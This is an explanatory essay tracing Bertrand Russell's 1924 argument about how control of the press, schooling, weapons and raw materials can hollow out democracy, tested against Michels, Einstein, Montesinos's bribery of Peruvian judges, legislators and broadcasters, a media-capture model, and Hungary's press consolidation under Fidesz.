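# How control of the press, schools, weapons and raw materials can hollow out democracy, from Bertrand Russell to AI

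## Russell's argument of 1924

A country can hold regular elections, seat a parliament and keep every civil right in law while a few people decide most of what its government does. This is hard to see from outside because nobody cancels a vote or sends soldiers into parliament. The country keeps its formal democracy, meaning that elections, parliaments and legal rights exist and operate, while its democratic control, the degree to which citizens' wishes actually determine decisions, shrinks. When the important decisions pass into a few hands, political writers call this a concentration of power.

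In *Icarus, or The Future of Science* (1924), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a short, gloomy account of how democracy could be hollowed out. He thought that whoever held an industrial country's weapons and raw materials could also direct its newspapers and schools, and through them its voters. Later writers, including people worried about artificial intelligence, have kept much of his theory but changed the four instruments of control.

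### A reply to Haldane

Russell was answering another short book, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), which the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had expanded from a talk he gave in February 1923 to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. In the Greek myth, Daedalus makes wings, and his son Icarus flies rashly and dies. Russell feared the same end for the populations whom scientists had taught to fly. He wrote that his experience of governments had made him sceptical. The British government had imprisoned him in 1918 over an article.

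Russell described *Daedalus* as an attractive picture of science in the service of happiness, which is a little unfair to it. Haldane opens on a battlefield of 1915 and ends by warning that the future will be "no primrose path". But he thought things might come right, because applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them and put an end to them. He also argued that as industries grow more interwoven, a stoppage in any one of them paralyses a dozen others, so owners come to want steady production more than the highest profit. They might then hand control of key industries to the workers to have fewer strikes.

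Russell saw the same interdependence as Haldane but expected the opposite result. Haldane thought the workers could credibly threaten to shut the system down, while Russell thought the people at the centre held that power. In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), Russell recalls living in an American farmhouse that ran entirely on electricity, where blizzards sometimes brought down the wires. If somebody had cut off the household deliberately to punish it for rebellion, it would soon have had to give in. Both kinds of leverage are real, but Haldane's works only while the owners cannot do without the workers, an assumption he did not think worth defending in 1923.

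### The argument in six steps

Russell wrote the argument as running prose, mixed with jokes and asides. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. Orders travel faster than people. In the old empires a provincial governor decided almost everything himself, and a ruler who disliked the result could only fight a civil war that he might lose. The telegraph, telephone and wireless carry instructions from a centre at once, and railways and steamers carry troops to any place that ignores them.
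2. News and schooling become uniform. One newspaper with a large circulation costs far less to produce and distribute than many with small ones, so a few papers reach most readers. The state sets the pattern of elementary schooling and trains the teachers to follow it.
3. Machines raise productivity, which frees labour for propaganda. Under that heading he put advertising, the cinema, the press, education, politics and religion.
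4. The executive officers of an organization can often decide its policy even where its rules give them no such right. If their position depends on persuasion, control of the organization's publicity lets them rely on a majority.
5. The same holds for political parties, whose leaders gain power as printed propaganda matters more. Democratic control therefore tends to diminish even where formal democracy increases, "except on a few questions which rouse strong popular passions."
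6. People with military and economic power can control education and the press, and so can usually secure what he called a "subservient democracy": an electorate that votes as they wish.

Step 2 rests on the fact that a newspaper with more sales can spread its fixed costs over more copies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper spends £1,000 a day (240,000 old pence) on reporting and typesetting before printing any copies. A paper that sells 20,000 copies must recover 12 pence on each, while one that sells a million must recover about a quarter of a penny. The small paper's higher price drives it out of business without any ban. This explains why there would be fewer newspapers, but not by itself why they would be obedient.

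Russell's example for step 4 is a railway company. The shareholders own it and formally control the directors, but they have no adequate means of organizing an opposition, and he judged the directors to be uncontrolled for all practical purposes. He thought an American railroad president was almost a monarch. By 1952 he had added that the directors of large corporations usually manage to pick their own successors and pass the choice off as an election. The railway directors do not need to deceive anyone. A majority of shareholders might dislike them and still lose, because each would first have to find thousands of strangers who felt the same. Control of publicity can therefore work either by changing people's minds or by keeping people who already agree from discovering it. Russell does not distinguish between the two, although they call for different remedies.

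Step 6, which concerns who is at the centre, is the weakest step in the argument. The earlier steps explain only how a centre gets its way. In support of step 6, Russell argued that coal, iron and oil were the bases of power, since modern war consisted in possessing them and the industrial skill to use them. He also thought that Parliament had controlled the British army since 1688 only because members and officers came from the same class, and that this control might end once Labour governed. But he gives only half a sentence to how owning a coalfield leads to influence over a newspaper. An owner might buy the newspaper, withdraw advertising from it, bribe its editor or get a friendly minister to threaten it. These methods leave different evidence and fail in different ways, so anyone testing the theory has to establish which one the owner used.

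Russell also writes as if those who control weapons and those who control raw materials were one group that wanted the same things. But armies normally answer to governments, and mines often belong to companies. When a government and a company disagree, voters may hear a good deal from both.

### Measuring organization

Russell thought the sensible question about organization was how much society needs, where, when and of what kind. He credited this habit of arguing in quantities to the political scientist Graham Wallas. He compared people who argue over whether society needs organization to two parties disputing the temperature of a room, one favouring absolute zero and the other the melting point of iron.

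So he defined the intensity of organization to which a person is subject as the proportion of that person's acts that the orders or advice of some group determine, whether the group acts through a democratic decision or an executive officer. He excluded the unconscious influence of groups, except where it makes conscious influence easier. A community's intensity is the average over its members.

A village of ten people will show how it works (the numbers are invented). Each villager performs 100 acts in a week. Eight are peasants who cannot read, and groups determine 10 of each peasant's acts. Two work on the railway. The company determines 60 of each railwayman's acts, his trade union 10, and his party and newspaper 5, which makes 75. The village average is

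(8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.23.

Now let six of the peasants take railway jobs. The average becomes

(2 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.62.

The village's figure can rise further without anyone changing work or joining anything, as in wartime, when the state takes up a larger part of everybody's life. If that raises the peasants' figure to 0.40 and the railwaymen's to 0.85, the village's figure reaches 0.76.

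None of these figures measures who gives the orders. The union determines 10 of the 75 organized acts in a railwayman's week. If the members really decide what the union does, about 13 per cent of his organized acts follow from decisions that he and his equals could have reversed. If the union's secretary then gains control of its newspaper and can count on a majority whatever he proposes, that share falls to zero, but the intensity of organization is still 0.75. Russell wrote that the degree of democracy, oligarchy (rule by a few) or monarchy in any organization should also be measured, but he gave no formula.

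Russell does not address a harder problem, which is what counts as one act. Choosing a wife is an act, and so is stopping a train at a signal, which a driver may do forty times in a day. If every act counts equally, the measure mostly reflects how repetitive a person's job is. Choosing weights would require most of the political judgement that he hoped to replace with arithmetic. It is probably best to treat intensity of organization as a clear idea that nobody can yet compute.

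Russell believed that an industrial world needed much more organization than it had in 1924, despite what he called a temperamental leaning to anarchism. He did not think a high intensity of organization was bad in itself, but its kind and purposes troubled him.

### The exception for strong passions

Russell's theory depends on the clause about popular passions in step 5, which allows that on a few questions the public decides, whatever the leaders have printed. Without that clause, the theory would imply that people who control the press and the schools always win, and a single lost election would refute it.

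Russell kept the exception for the rest of his career, in slightly different words. In 1952 he said that British civil servants settle most policy over the heads of their ministers, except on matters of party dispute that have been prominent in public debate. The later wording is better because an observer can check prominence in advance by counting headlines and debates. Passion is harder to check, and a defender of the theory could explain away any failure by declaring afterwards that voters must have felt strongly. Using the exception honestly requires evidence of the feeling from before the vote, such as protests, opinion polls or a jump in the price of something people buy every week.

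*Icarus* also contains a tension. The strongest collective passion Russell describes is nationalism, which he expected rival economic groups to foster in order to recruit supporters. He thought ordinary citizens seldom know what they are backing and cheer like spectators at a football match. If so, control produces some of the strong passions that are supposed to limit it. Anger over bread or wages seems a more reliable check than anger at foreigners, because people can compare what they are told with their own experience. Russell does not draw this distinction, but his argument seems to need it.

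### Rivalry, and a world government by force

Russell put little weight on the warning about subservient voters in *Icarus*. He saw nothing very tragic in groups becoming more disciplined and more docile to their leaders, except that almost all organization was national. He argued that industry had grown strong enough to organize each nation's economy but not the world's, and that the result was a struggle over markets and raw materials, with modern weapons.

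Russell thought that rivalry, rather than greed, was to blame, because rich and energetic people care more about beating their rivals than about gain. People who wanted only money would combine across borders, since a single oil trust would earn more than two rival ones. Similarly, two football teams would score far more often if they agreed to take turns kicking the ball into each goal, but nobody suggests this because the object is to win.

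He drew a strange hope from this. Because inventions keep raising the most efficient size for an organization and the planet has a fixed size, one organization could at some point run the whole world economy. If two groups then fought for mastery, the winner might set up that organization. He expected the winner to be cruel at first and to put down half a dozen revolts. After that the defeated would give up, the victors would feel safe and grow lazier and milder, and "a more thorough democracy" than that of 1924 might become possible. He named the United States as a possible winner. In his last sentence he also wondered whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable.

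This conflicts with the rest of his argument. A world government of that kind would hold all four instruments, and no outside rival could help or shelter an opposition. The six steps suggest that its subjects would become subservient and stay so. Russell would presumably reply that harshness comes from fear and competition, so rulers with nobody left to beat have no reason for it, but he gives no example of this happening. A few pages later he imagines a state that injects the children of the poor to make them disposed to obey, and says socialist oratory would be powerless against it. Rulers with that technique would feel perfectly secure, but their security would bring democracy no closer.

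By 1952 Russell had weakened the premise. He now traced both tyranny within states and conflict between them to the lust for power, which victory would not obviously end. He also saw a psychological obstacle, because war had been the chief source of social cohesion and a world state without enemies could apparently survive only by force. He still thought unification was probably necessary, since the alternatives were a return to barbarism or extinction.

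### Michels, Einstein and *Power*

Thirteen years before *Icarus*, the sociologist Robert Michels reached a similar conclusion about leaders and followers. He had observed them much more closely, as a member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* quotes his 1911 statement of the "iron law of oligarchy": "Who says organization says oligarchy."

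Michels, in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, grants that workers need organization, because a single worker is helpless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet and debate, so they appoint delegates. At first they keep the delegates under tight control. Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect the head of a league, and he could negotiate wages only with a written authority signed by every member. Many early English unions filled such posts by rotation or by lot. As the work comes to require law, bookkeeping and public speaking, the post goes to someone with training, who keeps it. The party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train such people. Of the 141 students Michels counted, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement, 49 obtained posts in it directly after the course, and 40 had to return to manual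 labour. Michels argues that ordinary members lose control as the membership and treasury grow and the party's press gains readers.

Michels adds that an oligarchy can form without control of coal or guns, and without bad intentions. It grows in the organizations that workers built to resist the owners, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that unions and opposition parties will check the people who hold Russell's instruments. Russell had a small example. His part-time gardener in wartime America announced triumphantly that the union had won a closed shop (a workplace that employs only union members), and reported a little later, with less enthusiasm, that the dues had gone up and all the extra money had gone to the secretary's salary.

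Michels's evidence supports little more than a tendency, which falls short of a law. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), a hostile essay, concedes that large parties at least tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries. Michels studied control inside organizations, but voters who cannot steer any one party may still remove its leaders by choosing another party. This point mattered a good deal to theorists of elites after 1950.

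Albert Einstein's *Why Socialism?* (1949) focuses on money, where Russell had focused on coal and arms. Einstein argued that competition and technical progress concentrate private capital in few hands. Private capitalists then largely finance or otherwise influence the political parties, which select the members of the legislature. The same capitalists also control the press, radio and education, directly or indirectly, so in most cases a citizen cannot reach objective conclusions. Einstein adds party finance to Russell's argument. Party finance can influence legislators without changing voters' opinions, so in principle it could hollow out a democracy even if the newspapers were excellent.

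Einstein makes a more absolute claim than Russell but gives less evidence for it. He writes that capitalists "inevitably" control the sources of information, where Russell writes "usually", and he makes no exception for strong passions. He cites no election or law as an example. His own essay contains a counterexample, since he notes that workers had won better terms through long political struggles. Monthly Review (2000), which first printed the essay, took *Time*'s issue on Einstein as person of the century as confirmation, because it left out both his socialism and the FBI's growing surveillance of him. The omission is telling, but a single magazine is weak evidence for control of the whole press.

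Einstein's remedy was a planned economy, but he also asked how anyone would then keep the bureaucracy from becoming all-powerful. Russell shared this worry, writing that socialism would do little more than exchange one set of masters for another unless somebody could keep officials within bounds.

*Power* (1938) came between these works, and in it Russell tried to make power the basic concept of social science, as energy is in physics. He had changed his mind since *Icarus*, which treated control of opinion as a result of control over armaments and raw materials. *Power* lists wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion as forms of power that can turn into one another, and denies that any of them is the source of the rest. Someone could start with a newspaper or a church and end up with an army. The later theory is better, but it undermines his neat prediction of 1924, because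 knowing who owns a country's coal is no longer enough to tell who rules it.

By 1952 Russell had almost reversed this order. He imagined future scientists finding out how much it costs per head to make children believe that snow is black. Once they had perfected the method, a government in charge of schooling for a generation could control its subjects without armies or policemen. He acknowledged that the influence of home would get in the way.

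### The fifty-year forecast

Russell expected governments to gain still more power in "the next fifty years or so", and to become increasingly the kind that the holders of armaments and raw materials wanted. He thought the forms of democracy might survive in western countries. The fifty years ended around 1974, so this part of his argument can be checked against what happened.

The best-known count comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *The Third Wave* (1991), and covers countries with more than a million people.

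| Year | Democracies | Countries counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 29 | 64 | 45% |
| 1942 | 12 | 61 | 20% |
| 1962 | 36 | 111 | 32% |
| 1973 | 30 | 122 | 25% |

The first twenty years seem to support Russell. He had written that recent events in Russia, Hungary, Italy, Spain and Bavaria showed how frail democracy was, and more than half of the world's democracies then disappeared. The recovery after 1945 fits his argument less well. Whether democracy declined over the whole period depends on the measure used. The number of democracies rose by one, but their share of all countries fell by almost half, because the world gained 58 countries and most of the new ones, many of them former colonies, were not democracies.

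In western Europe the forms of democracy did survive, or came back after the German occupation, as Russell had thought they might. His more specific worry about armies was not borne out in Britain, where Labour took office in 1924 and several times afterwards and the army obeyed. It was closer to what happened in France, where a revolt of the army in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958, and closer still to what happened in Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. But the generals in Brazil and Chile seized power without first securing a subservient electorate in Russell's sense, and Chile's closed the congress altogether. In Portugal, army officers who wanted a democracy overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974, and free elections followed a year later.

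All of these counts measure formal democracy, but the central claim of *Icarus* is about democratic control. A table of 30 democracies would look the same if the voters in every one of them were subservient, because a government can get a majority either by winning honestly or by training its voters to agree with it. Telling the two apart requires a place where control of the press or the schools changed and little else did, such as a valley that receives a television signal when the next one doesn't, or a country where a new curriculum begins with children born after a certain date. Researchers can use such cases to test the claims that this control alters votes and beliefs, that having only a few owners makes the news more uniform, that publicity keeps directors in office, and that leaders lose on questions where the public already felt strongly.

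Other parts of the argument cannot be tested in this way. Russell says that the powerful "can" control the press and "usually" succeed, but he does not say how rarely they would have to succeed for him to be wrong. He says that governments will tend to be the kind that certain men desire, but any government fits that claim unless somebody records those desires beforehand. He expects a world state to grow milder once its rulers feel safe, but he gives no date by which this should happen, so a century of tyranny would not prove him wrong.

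## Peru, 1990 to 2000: the price of judges, legislators and television

In the 1990s Peru had a constitution, opposition parties, regular elections and a supreme court, but its intelligence chief paid judges, legislators and television owners to do what he wanted. He filmed the payments and collected receipts. Two Stanford researchers, McMillan and Zoido, used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to work out how much he had paid to control each part of the state. Their figures bear on a question Russell skipped, which is how the people who control a country's weapons come to direct its news.

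Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990. Annual inflation was above 7,000 per cent, and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was waging an insurgency in which 69,000 people would die. Fujimori chose Vladimiro Montesinos as his adviser. The army had dishonourably discharged Montesinos on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had later worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He ran the national intelligence service (SIN, from its Spanish initials).

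In April 1992 Fujimori closed the congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed many judges, while the army sent tanks through the streets. Most Peruvians supported him, but they also wanted a new congress. The United States warned that its aid was at risk, and the Organization of American States threatened sanctions. So Fujimori restored formal democracy but kept most of the power the coup had given him. A new assembly wrote a constitution that let him stand again, and in 1995 he won 64 per cent of the vote and a majority in congress. *The Permanent Coup* (2005), the opening chapter of a University of Pittsburgh Press history of Fujimori's rule, describes how that majority then took instructions from Montesinos and dismantled the checks in the regime's own constitution. These votes in congress attracted much less attention abroad than an obviously rigged count or a jailed opposition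 would have, either of which would have made Peru a pariah.

### Contracts that no court would enforce

In American RadioWorks' *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, McMillan describes an official who pays bribes in order to govern, whereas most people think of bribes as enriching officials.

Governing by bribery is awkward because neither side can sue if the other cheats. Montesinos usually paid by the month, so anyone who broke a promise lost the remaining payments. He haggled, but he tended to leave the other side with a good deal and a reason to return. His films of the bribes gave him proof against everyone he had paid. They could also have destroyed President Fujimori, which made it hard for the president to dismiss him.

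Opposition legislators who changed sides in 2000 signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a promise on their honour. In one promise, congressman Mario González Inga agreed to take instructions directly from "the bearer of this document". The owners of Channel 2 signed something closer to a commercial contract with Montesinos, which called him "the Contractor". For $500,000 a month, he could inspect each day's news before it was broadcast, and the channel could air nothing about candidates or politics without his written approval. He owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day if he paid late, and he kept the only copy of the contract.

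Montesinos seldom needed to bribe military officers, because he controlled their promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. He reportedly blackmailed other officers with films from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras.

The military also helped to pay for the rest. According to testimony by the SIN's administrative director, other public agencies gave the service $66.5 million between 1992 and 2000, on top of its own secret budget, and $40.4 million of this came from the Ministry of Defence. When the owner of a cable news service needed support, Montesinos found a military buyer for his shares. Nobody can trace a particular dollar from the military to a television station, but the general route is clear enough. Control of the security services gave Montesinos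 money that no legislator could inspect, and he used it to buy influence over the news. McMillan and Zoido do not list mining companies among the sources of money, though Russell might have expected to find them there.

### What the records contain

Peru's congress holds more than 1,600 of the videotapes and has released only some of them. McMillan and Zoido used published transcripts covering 66 meetings, together with receipts that a Peruvian journalist gave them, reports by congressional commissions, and testimony from subordinates who talked in exchange for shorter sentences. They also interviewed prosecutors, former officials and a former SIN agent. The prices they report cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to secure Fujimori a third term.

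| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million at the large channels | over $3 million |

The figure for judges is the least reliable. The receipts add up to only about $100,000 a month, if the payments were monthly, and McMillan and Zoido estimated the rest by assuming what another 26 judges had received. The figures for television leave out favours. Montesinos arranged for a bank to refinance two channels' debts, and the state became the country's largest advertiser.

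McMillan and Zoido estimate that a television owner was typically paid about a hundred times as much as a politician. The total paid to television owners was closer to ten times the total paid to politicians, because there were many more politicians than channels. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

### Why television cost most

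McMillan and Zoido think television owners received larger bribes than judges mainly because of how many people Montesinos had to bribe in each group. The owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them, although their channels were heavily in debt.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bought twelve defectors, two more than he needed, so that no single one could demand more by threatening to leave. He paid five other legislators to stay in their parties and inform on them. In all, he paid only 17 of the 69 opposition members, so a legislator who asked for too much could expect him to try a colleague. Supreme Court judges were in the same position, because he needed only three of the five for a majority.

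Montesinos could not treat broadcasters in this way. If he paid four popular channels to ignore a scandal and a fifth reported it, viewers would still hear about it and the money would be wasted. Every owner could therefore demand a large part of what silence was worth to Montesinos, however many of the others he had already bribed.

Television could also create what game theorists call common knowledge, which courts and legislators could not do by themselves. A citizen who learns that officials are stealing gains little by protesting alone. To expect others to join her, she needs to know that they have heard the news and that they know she has heard it too. A broadcast to millions makes this possible at once. Russell's railway shareholders had the same problem coordinating with one another.

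McMillan and Zoido put the argument in symbols. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his position, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judges. They argue that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the media helps him on its own, and controlling the judges as well helps him more. Without the media, controlling the judges doesn't help him, because a government that is exposed falls even if the judges are on its side.

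This may well be right about Peru, but the prices do not prove it, because a high price may show only that the seller has no competitor. Even if Montesinos had valued a majority in congress and silence on television equally, he would have paid far less for the majority, because he could buy the ten votes from any of 69 people but could buy Channel 4's silence only from Channel 4.

Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said that he had refused $19 million for a government veto over his news. In 1997 the channel reported that the SIN had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government then cancelled Ivcher's citizenship. Because Peruvian law barred foreigners from owning a television channel, a compliant judge could hand control to minority shareholders friendly to Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido list a $5,000 payment to a judge in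 the case. If payments of that size helped Montesinos gain influence over the channel that $19 million had not bought, the courts were worth much more to him than he paid for them.

The seizure brought protesters onto the streets of Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives, which may be why he did it only once. Coercing small outlets carried little political risk, and it left no bribes to count. *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, describes how Radio Ancash, in the port of Chimbote, broadcast a local poll unfavourable to Fujimori. The tax authority then gave the owner three days to produce his records or pay a fine of about $45,000, and he eventually took the news presenter off the air.

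### A model of the last honest broadcaster

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, turned the point about the fifth channel into a general model of media capture, meaning control of what news outlets report through ownership, bribes, advertising or regulation, without open censorship. A politician in office is good with probability γ and bad otherwise. If she is bad, the media find proof of it with probability q. She sees what they have found and privately offers each outlet a payment for its silence. Each outlet accepts or publishes, and then the voters choose between her and an unknown challenger. Four more quantities decide the result:

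- n is the number of outlets, all of which hold the same proof.
- a is what an outlet earns from its audience if it alone publishes. If m outlets publish, each earns a/m.
- r is what re-election is worth to the politician.
- τ is the transaction cost: she must spend τ dollars to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.

It might seem enough to repay each outlet for the sales it gives up. If all n outlets would otherwise publish, each gives up a/n, so the payments would come to τa altogether, however many outlets there were. But no outlet will accept that. Once the others have agreed to keep quiet, any one of them can break the story alone and earn the whole of a. The politician must therefore pay every outlet τa, as if it were the only one in the country. Silence costs her nτa, and she buys it only if

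n ≤ r/(τa).

In a hypothetical example, an exclusive is worth $2 million to an outlet, re-election is worth $10 million to the politician, and τ is 1.5, so each outlet costs her $3 million.

| Outlets | Cost if each accepted its share of lost sales | Actual cost of silence | Does she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $3 million | yes |
| 2 | $3 million | $6 million | yes |
| 3 | $3 million | $9 million | yes |
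| 4 | $3 million | $12 million | no |

A fourth outlet keeps all four free, because she will not pay any of them unless she can silence them all. A higher transaction cost, τ, has a similar effect. If τ rises to 2, each outlet costs her $4 million to silence, and three are enough to keep the news free. Besley and Prat expect τ to be low for state broadcasters and for owners with other businesses that a minister can favour. A government whose friends buy up the press, as in Hungary after 2010, can reduce both τ and the number of outlets, n.

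In the model, no one uses propaganda to change voters' minds. When the media are silent, voters learn nothing about the incumbent and have no reason to prefer an unknown challenger, so a bad incumbent always stays in office. When the media are free, the chance that voters remove the incumbent is q(1 − γ), where q is the chance that proof against a bad incumbent turns up and γ is the share of politicians who are good. If proof turns up half the time and 60 per cent of politicians are good, that chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

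Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. As they acknowledge, this cannot show causation, because a ruler who stays for decades has plenty of time to acquire newspapers.

Peru fits the model's explanation of prices better than its prediction that a politician buys every outlet or none. Montesinos paid the large channels but not the newspapers *El Comercio* and *La República*, the magazine *Caretas* or a small cable news station, Canal N. In the model, a single free outlet informs every voter, so paying the others would have been a waste of money. In Peru, the free outlets had small audiences. Canal N charged a monthly fee that most households could not afford and had only tens of thousands of subscribers. Montesinos dismissed *El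 Comercio* for its print run of 80,000 and said he worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

### Did the silence win votes?

On one tape, Montesinos tells associates that paying the television channels "is why we have won", though on the same occasion he exaggerates how much he was paying. The records are good evidence of what he believed and of what he got from broadcasters. For example, he could boast that no channel had shown a press conference held by Alberto Andrade, an opposition candidate for president, though Canal N had. But the amount he spent does not measure the effect on voters.

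Voters had other reasons to be grateful to Fujimori. By the time he won re-election in 1995, inflation had fallen to 10 per cent and the police had captured the leader of the Shining Path. That election also came three years before the bribe data begin. The polls described in the University of Pittsburgh Press history also cast doubt on the idea that Peruvians were simply persuaded. They often approved of Fujimori in general but disapproved of his conduct on military, human rights and constitutional questions. Polls also showed opposition to his plans for another re-election, but he went ahead anyway.

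The first round of the 2000 election is the nearest thing to a test of whether the bought coverage won votes. Channels 2 and 4 were under contract from November 1999 to April 2000, and the tabloids were selling Montesinos front-page headlines for $3,000 to $4,000 each. Fujimori still failed to avoid a runoff in April. He might have done much worse with honest television, and the receipts can't rule that out. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar voters who saw different news. Comparing Canal N's subscribers with their neighbours would not work, because the subscribers were already better off.

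### The tape of September 2000

Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper, took one of the videotapes from his office, and two opposition congressmen obtained it. One of them, Fernando Olivera, played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. AP's *Secret video thrusts Peru spy chief into political scandal* reported the next day that the tape ran for 56 minutes and had poor sound. The pictures were clear enough to show Congressman Alberto Kouri signing a document and Montesinos handing him what looked like a thick wad of notes. Montesinos was paying Kouri $15,000 to join Fujimori's side.

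Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. Canal N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe. Then the bribed channels began to show it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the owners saw no point in hiding what so many people had already seen or heard about. Kouri helped spread the news by going on television to say the money was a personal loan.

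Two days after the first broadcast, Fujimori announced that he would dismantle the SIN and call new elections. He promised that "the person who is speaking will obviously not participate," according to The Irish Times' *Peruvians protest as video scandal prompts Fujimori to call poll*.

A free outlet was not enough by itself. On 29 February *El Comercio*, owned by the same family as Canal N, accused Fujimori's coalition of forging more than a million signatures to register him as a candidate. Prosecutors responded with a case against the paper, and Fujimori stayed in the race. Montesinos could answer a printed accusation with denials and counter-accusations, but a film of him counting out money was much harder to answer that way. The kind of evidence therefore mattered, as did the bribed channels' decision to show the film too. The regime was also weaker in September than it had been in February.

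The election accounts for part of that weakness. Fujimori's opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the runoff and alleged fraud. International observers, including a mission of the Organization of American States, condemned the vote, according to the Wilson Center, and protesters fought the police during the inauguration in July. Four days after the tape appeared, Human Rights Watch (2000) noted the suspicion that Fujimori had also bribed his way to a majority in congress. Economic growth had also slowed, averaging 1.2 per cent a year from 1998 to 2000, against 4 per cent over the decade from 1991. But both grievances were months or years old by September, and neither had made him give up office. The tape explains why he gave way that week, though it probably explains much less of why the public was ready to force him out.

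Divisions inside the regime are harder to weigh, partly because the tape caused some of them. Pinchi Pinchi's betrayal came before the broadcast and made it possible. Once Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos threatened to release more tapes. Opposition politicians told The Independent that the film might have turned the armed forces against the president. One of them, Carlos Ferrero, argued that Fujimori would never have made his announcement if he still had their support, but Ferrero was guessing from outside the regime. The Independent also reported that after four days of silence the armed forces publicly backed both Fujimori and the dismissal of Montesinos. The generals may have wavered, or they may have been waiting to see which man would win, but the officers Montesinos had promoted did not save him.

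Exposing a leader's abuses does not always bring him down. In 2000 a Ukrainian opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate the vote. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma waited until they went home. The Ukrainian recordings were audio only, and they circulated on the internet because Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television. But Ukraine and Peru differed in many other ways, and one comparison is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

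The institutions that Fujimori had kept up for foreign approval also contributed to his fall. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, a later study of the transition, argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules helped to end it. Montesinos fled in September, and by November the majority he had bought in congress had lost control of the chamber to the opposition. On 20 November Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo. Congress refused to accept it, declared him morally unfit for office and, on 22 November, swore in Valentín Paniagua to lead a caretaker government until new elections.

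## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: a captured press and a lost election

Montesinos had to pay Peru's broadcasters every month to keep them quiet. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had less need for bribes because his business allies came to own many of the outlets. His party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010 and again in 2014, 2018 and 2022. On 12 April 2026 it lost heavily to Tisza, a party that had fought its first election less than two years earlier. Hungary is a better test of Russell's theory than Peru because the same government, with an increasingly friendly press, won three elections while in office and then lost the fourth.

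### How Fidesz took over the news

Fidesz began by taking control of the media regulator. Barki, Horváth and colleagues (2025), in *Sovereignist Media Policy*, trace most of what followed to the media laws of 2010. These laws allowed media ownership to become very concentrated, ended the independence of the public broadcasters and put the media authority under one party's control. *Hungary 2026* (2026), by the Florence media research centre CMPF, found that Fidesz had nominated every member of the authority's Media Council, including former party communications directors.

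Mertek Media Monitor (2024), a Hungarian research group, found that the council obviously favoured pro-government investors and churches when it awarded radio frequencies. The council also appointed the head of MTVA, the fund that from 2011 ran public television, public radio and the national news agency, MTI. The Euromedia Ownership Monitor notes that MTI gave its news to other outlets free. Russell had expected the cheapest newspaper to win, and no paid news agency could undercut MTI. A small radio station without reporters could fill its bulletins with MTI's news, and its listeners might never learn that government appointees had edited it.

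Much of the remaining control over the press came through advertising money. Until 2015 the party's leading financier and chief media supporter was the businessman Lajos Simicska. Mertek Media Monitor found that state bodies cut their advertising with companies tied to the left to almost nothing, while Simicska's companies received an outsize share. Then he publicly attacked Orbán, and state advertisers suspended their campaigns in his outlets. Once new pro-government owners appeared, the advertisers spent money with them faster than ever before. Bátorfy and Urbán (2019), in *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*, studied this spending from 2006 to 2017 and concluded that it served as censorship as well as favouritism. Ministers did not have to forbid stories, because any publisher could see that criticism would mean losing state advertising. Atlatszo's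 *This is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary* describes research into how threats and blackmail diverted private companies' advertising too.

The quarrel also showed that relying on friends was risky, because Simicska took his newspapers with him when he changed sides. Orbán's other allies soon acquired replacements. Andrew Vajna, a government commissioner, owned the television channel TV2 and the Rádió1 network. In October 2016 the publisher of *Népszabadság*, the leading left-wing daily, closed the paper. Within weeks the publisher's Austrian owner sold the company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán who became the richest man in Hungary.

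In November 2018 the friendly owners donated their media companies overnight to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials), which came to coordinate nearly 500 outlets. The government declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, so the competition authority could not review it. Businessmen don't usually give away companies they regard as their own, so the donors may have been holding the outlets on the party's behalf. Or they may have expected to benefit from the state in some other way. In either case, the foundation solved the problem that Simicska had caused, because it has no owner who can fall out with the prime minister.

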